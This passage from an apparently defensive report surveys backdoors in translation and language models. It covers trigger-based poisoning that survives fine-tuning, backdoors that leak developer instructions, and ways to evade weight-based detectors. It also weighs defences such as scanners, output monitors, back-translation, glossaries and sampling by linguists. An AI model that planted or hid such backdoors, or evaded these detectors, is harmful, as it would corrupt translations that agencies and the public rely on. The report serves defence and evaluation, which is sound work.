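The simple backdoor's trigger was a fixed string of rare tokens. For the persistent backdoor, the researchers searched for a string that made learning the backdoor change the model in much the same direction as learning the normal task, so clean fine-tuning on that task also strengthens the backdoor. The persistent backdoor also survived further training on programming and mathematics, with success rates of 99% to 100%, as long as the new data included some clean examples of the original task. Without those examples, success in the largest model fell to 67%, but the model also became worse at the task.

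This method is a poor fit for targeted mistranslation, because an attacker targeting a particular minister's name can't switch to a more convenient string. Cui and colleagues also tested a method that edits the model's weights directly, without searching for a suitable string. It worked only about half of the time in the two larger models, but fine-tuning barely weakened it. This second method might work better for names, though nobody seems to have tried it on a translation model.

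Other recent attacks also survived fine-tuning. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes an attack that makes a model reveal its developer's instructions when the input reaches a certain length. After the model was fine-tuned on the unrelated task of sorting news articles, the attack still worked about 40% of the time, and the model sorted the articles as well as one without a backdoor.

Fine-tuning can even activate a dormant attack. In *All-in-One* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a Llama model containing such an attack on harmless text. With programming examples, the attack stayed mostly inactive and then disappeared. With Wikipedia text, it became active within 100 training steps, with success rates of 71% and 93% in two versions of the test, and was still active after 1,500 steps. The researchers don't yet know which kinds of data have this effect.

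Fine-tuning on clean data is a reasonable defence against poisoned text from the web, but a weak one against a model that an attacker built. In both cases, the buyer should test important names again after fine-tuning.

### Searching a model for backdoors

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for models with downloadable weights. The scanner works because models tend to memorise some of their poisoned training examples. According to The Hacker News (2026), it extracts memorised text from the model, isolates suspicious fragments, and ranks them by how they affect the model's output and attention. Customers of closed services can't use it because they don't have access to the weights.

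*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

The scanner may also miss triggers that aren't fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model wrote freely was related to this trigger. A surname should be easier to find because it is a fixed string, but a translation model will also have memorised many innocent names, and a well-made poisoned sentence pair looks like any other.

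Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found triggers without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the trusted base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. It then compares the result with those from a few clean fine-tuned versions of the same base, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test.

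Khilar also built two attacks that defeat the method. In the more effective one, the attacker trains the model to keep that measurement low, which did not reduce accuracy or the backdoor's success. The models in the main test had fewer than half a billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues found in the TrojAI programme that weight analysis became less effective as models grew. The method may also miss poison that a translation model picked up from web text, because that poison may already be in the base model, in which case the subtraction cancels it out.

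Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes planting a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons, and says the most capable AI agents can detect such edits. By contrast, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* found that some of the methods it compared could detect that a model had been poisoned, but none could reliably reveal the backdoor. Such a warning might lead a buyer to reject a model, but it wouldn't help an agency find the wrong names in thousands of existing translations.

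Switching a backdoor off is also hard without knowing the trigger. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to do this in 16 models by pushing the models' internal activity in a direction that earlier work had used to detect backdoors. This worked no better than pushing in random directions. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but a real user wouldn't know the trigger.

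### Watching the output for signs of a backdoor

Sun, Li and colleagues ran the main detection test on translation in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation* (2021). They poisoned English-to-German systems so that any input with a trigger produced the same short malicious text instead of a translation. To detect this, they changed each input slightly, by paraphrasing it or deleting a word, and looked for a large change in the output.

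Their best method uses a second system that translates in the opposite direction. If x is the input, y its translation, and x′ and y′ the changed input and its translation, then

score = |log P(x | y) − log P(x′ | y′)| / length of x

The reverse system estimates how likely each input is, given its translation. A malicious output is unrelated to the input, so P(x | y) is tiny. If the change removes the trigger, y′ is a normal translation and P(x′ | y′) is much higher. A large score therefore suggests a backdoor. These results are from the larger of two datasets and include a simpler method for comparison. That method deletes one word at a time and checks how much the meaning of the translation changes.

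| Kind of trigger | Reverse system: detected | Reverse system: false alarms | Word deletion: detected | Word deletion: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted rare word | 98% | 2% | 98% | 4% |
| Sentence structure | 95% | 3% | 57% | 38% |
| Combination of synonyms | 93% | 4% | 65% | 28% |
| No inserted trigger | 90% | 14% | 52% | 48% |

Word deletion works well against a strange inserted word, but in the last row it is barely better than chance. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023) reports the same weakness in a wider group of defences, which work against single-word triggers but have little effect on whole-sentence ones.

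Even a method with the best figures would raise many false alarms if triggers were rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 sentences contain a trigger. With a 98% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate, the method would flag 49 of those sentences and 199 clean ones, so only about one alarm in five would be real.

A single changed name would also be much harder to detect than an output unrelated to the input. In a hypothetical 25-word sentence, an unrelated output might lower the log-probability of every source word by 8, giving a score of about 8. A wrong surname might lower only one word's by 8, giving a score of 8/25, or 0.32, which a normal paraphrase could also produce. Deleting the name from the source reveals little, because its translation should disappear too. The method also needs a reverse system trained on clean data, which a buyer may not have. Sun and colleagues added one poisoned pair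 for every two clean ones, far more than an attacker could add through the web. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on a newer translator.

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that needs only the probability of each token as the model produces it. A model with a fixed-output backdoor was trained on the attacker's sentence thousands of times, so it produces the whole sentence with near certainty, whereas normal text has points where several words are plausible. The monitor raises an alarm when more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99%.

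In tests on three language models and three datasets, ConfGuard detected between 94% and 99.8% of backdoored outputs on average, with false alarm rates between 1.4% and 18.6%, and added almost no delay. But the tests covered question answering and chat, not translation, and the attacker's outputs were strings such as a web link or a computer command. A surname is usually only a few tokens long, which is too short to set off the alarm. Shortening the run of tokens needed to trigger it would cause more false alarms.

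Cui and colleagues tested BadActs, a detector that examines a model's internal activity, on their persistent backdoor. In this test, which didn't involve translation either, it caught 99% of the inputs with the trigger but also flagged 10% of clean ones. At that rate, an agency with 10,000 clean documents would have to check about 1,000 of them unnecessarily.

### Cleaning the input

Software can remove invisible characters and replace lookalike letters before translation. This takes little computation and should stop many of the attacks that hide changes in the text, as well as some backdoors. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* uses lookalike letters as triggers and reports success rates as high as 95.1% in translation. Its researchers admit that a simple spelling check can remove these triggers, although it takes time and may delete legitimate characters, such as those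 in a mathematical formula. They therefore designed another kind of trigger, a fluent sentence written by a language model. No character check would catch such a sentence, or an ordinary surname used as a trigger, because both contain only normal characters.

If the translator is a large language model, a prompt that separates the source text from the instructions also helps, although Qin and colleagues' 2026 results suggest that about half of injections would still work.

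Checking the output can catch some of the rest. Miceli-Barone and Sun also tested whether each output was in the expected language. When the text told general-purpose models to answer instead of translating, 27% of their outputs were in the wrong language, which is easy to detect. Models fine-tuned for translation almost always used the right language, even though a language model judge classed 26% of their outputs as answers. Checking for a final question mark helped little more, since 95% of those outputs had one. Either the judge wrongly classed many translations as answers, or the checks missed most of the answers. Neither check would detect a name changed by an injected instruction.

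### Comparing the translation with the source

Back-translating the output and comparing it with the original can reveal a reversed statement or a missing sentence to someone who doesn't know the target language. It is less reliable at catching inserted words of the kind Wang and colleagues used in 2021, because translation systems tend to drop them. If a poisoned system inserts "dopey" before Einstein's name and the reverse system drops it, the result matches the original. The reverse system may also have learned from the same poisoned pairs, in which case it will hide the error by translating "stop refugees" back into the German for "help refugees".

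A buyer can also compare translations from two independently built systems. The comparison should focus on names, numbers and negations rather than the full wording, because sound translations often differ in wording. The main weakness is that systems from different companies may have learned from the same public corpora. If both training sets include the same poisoned pairs, both systems can make the same mistake, and their agreement will make it look more credible. The buyer should ask what data each system was trained on, although many suppliers won't say.

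Wallace and colleagues found in 2020 that Google, Bing and Systran were all susceptible to every type of adversarial attack they tried. But an input that worked against one system often failed against another, so comparing translations from two systems would have exposed many of the errors.

An organisation can keep a glossary of approved translations for the names that matter most. Software can make the translation system use them, or raise an alarm when an approved translation is missing. This would stop Keller from becoming Kessler, but only if Keller is in the glossary. It would not catch the added word in "fraud Albert Einstein", because the name itself is correct.

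Automatic name matching doesn't need a list. A program finds the names in the source and looks for a similar name in the translation. This is fairly simple between languages with the same alphabet, but across alphabets one name can have several correct spellings. "Gaddafi" and "Qadhafi" are both correct spellings of the Libyan leader's name, and they differ by two letters. Turning "Keller" into "Kessler" also takes two changes, so a program tolerant enough to accept both spellings of "Gaddafi" would also accept "Kessler" as a match for "Keller".

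Counting the documents that contain a name is a cruder but easier check. If a name appears in 50 source documents but in only 10 of their translations, something is wrong, whatever the translator wrote instead. The program must be able to recognise the name in the source, including its different endings. An attack that alters only one or two documents would hardly change the count.

No published test seems to measure how many planted errors a glossary, name matching or counting would catch. All three also need written source text, so for speech the organisation has to start with a transcript, which an altered recording may also have corrupted. Converting a recording to a coarser format stopped most of Liu and colleagues' 2025 attacks on speech, but an attacker who expects the conversion could design noise that survives it.

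### How many documents should linguists check?

People who know both languages can find any of these errors, but they can't read everything. Suppose an attack has altered a name in 38 of an agency's 10,000 translated documents, and linguists compare a random 5% of the documents with the originals. Each altered document has a 95% chance of escaping the check, so the chance that they check at least one is

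1 − 0.95³⁸ ≈ 0.86, or 86%

With only three altered documents, it is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14, or 14%

The linguists would need to check about 63% of the collection to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the three.

Checking a document is not the same as noticing the error. A tired linguist may read past a plausible surname, or correct it as an ordinary mistake and tell nobody. If the linguist notices and reports a fraction d of the errors, and n documents are affected, the chance of discovering the problem is

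1 − (1 − 0.05 × d)ⁿ

| Documents affected | Every error noticed | Half noticed | One in five noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 86% | 62% | 32% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% | 10% |
| 3 | 14% | 7% | 3% |

Random checks therefore find widespread errors but often miss rare ones. They are also inefficient if the agency already knows which names it cares about. Suppose 50 documents mention the official in the original language and 38 of the translations are wrong. If linguists search the originals for the name and pick five of the 50 at random, they have a 99.96% chance of seeing at least one wrong translation. They check five documents instead of 500, but this only protects the names they search for.

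### Which errors does each defence catch?

Most ratings in this table are judgements based on how each defence works, since few defences have published tests on translation. "Often" means the defence should catch the error unless one of the failures above applies.

| Defence | Insertion | Replacement | Omission | Prompt injection | Altered audio | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | Often, for web poison | Untested | Untested | No | No | Medium: computing and checked pairs for each name |
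| Scanning the model | Untested | Untested | Untested | No | No | Medium: needs the weights and expert staff |
| Monitoring for backdoors | Long text only | Whole sentences only | Unclear | Unclear | No | Low to medium: may need a clean reverse system |
| Normalising characters | Only if characters are the cause | Only if characters are the cause | Only if characters are the cause | No | No | Very low |
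| Separating instructions from text | No | No | No | Partly | No | Very low |
| Back-translation | Partly | Often | Often | Often | No | Low: one more translation |
| Second system | Often | Often | Often | Often | Partly | Medium: another system to buy and run |
| Glossary | No | Listed names | Listed names | Listed names | No | Medium: someone must keep it up to date |
| Name matching or counting | No | Partly | Names only | Names only | No | Low, but false alarms take time |
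| Linguist compares with the original | Often | Often | Often | Often | Often | Very high |

A buyer with little money could start by normalising characters, separating instructions from the text and counting a few dozen important names. A second translation system adds the most coverage for its cost, if it was trained on different data. It makes sense to have linguists review only documents where the two translations differ on a name, a number or a negation, and any sentence that somebody is about to act on.

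Speech translation has the weakest protection, because most of the easy checks need a written original. An agency that translates recordings should keep them, so that someone who knows the language can listen to any phrase that seems threatening in translation before anyone responds to it.
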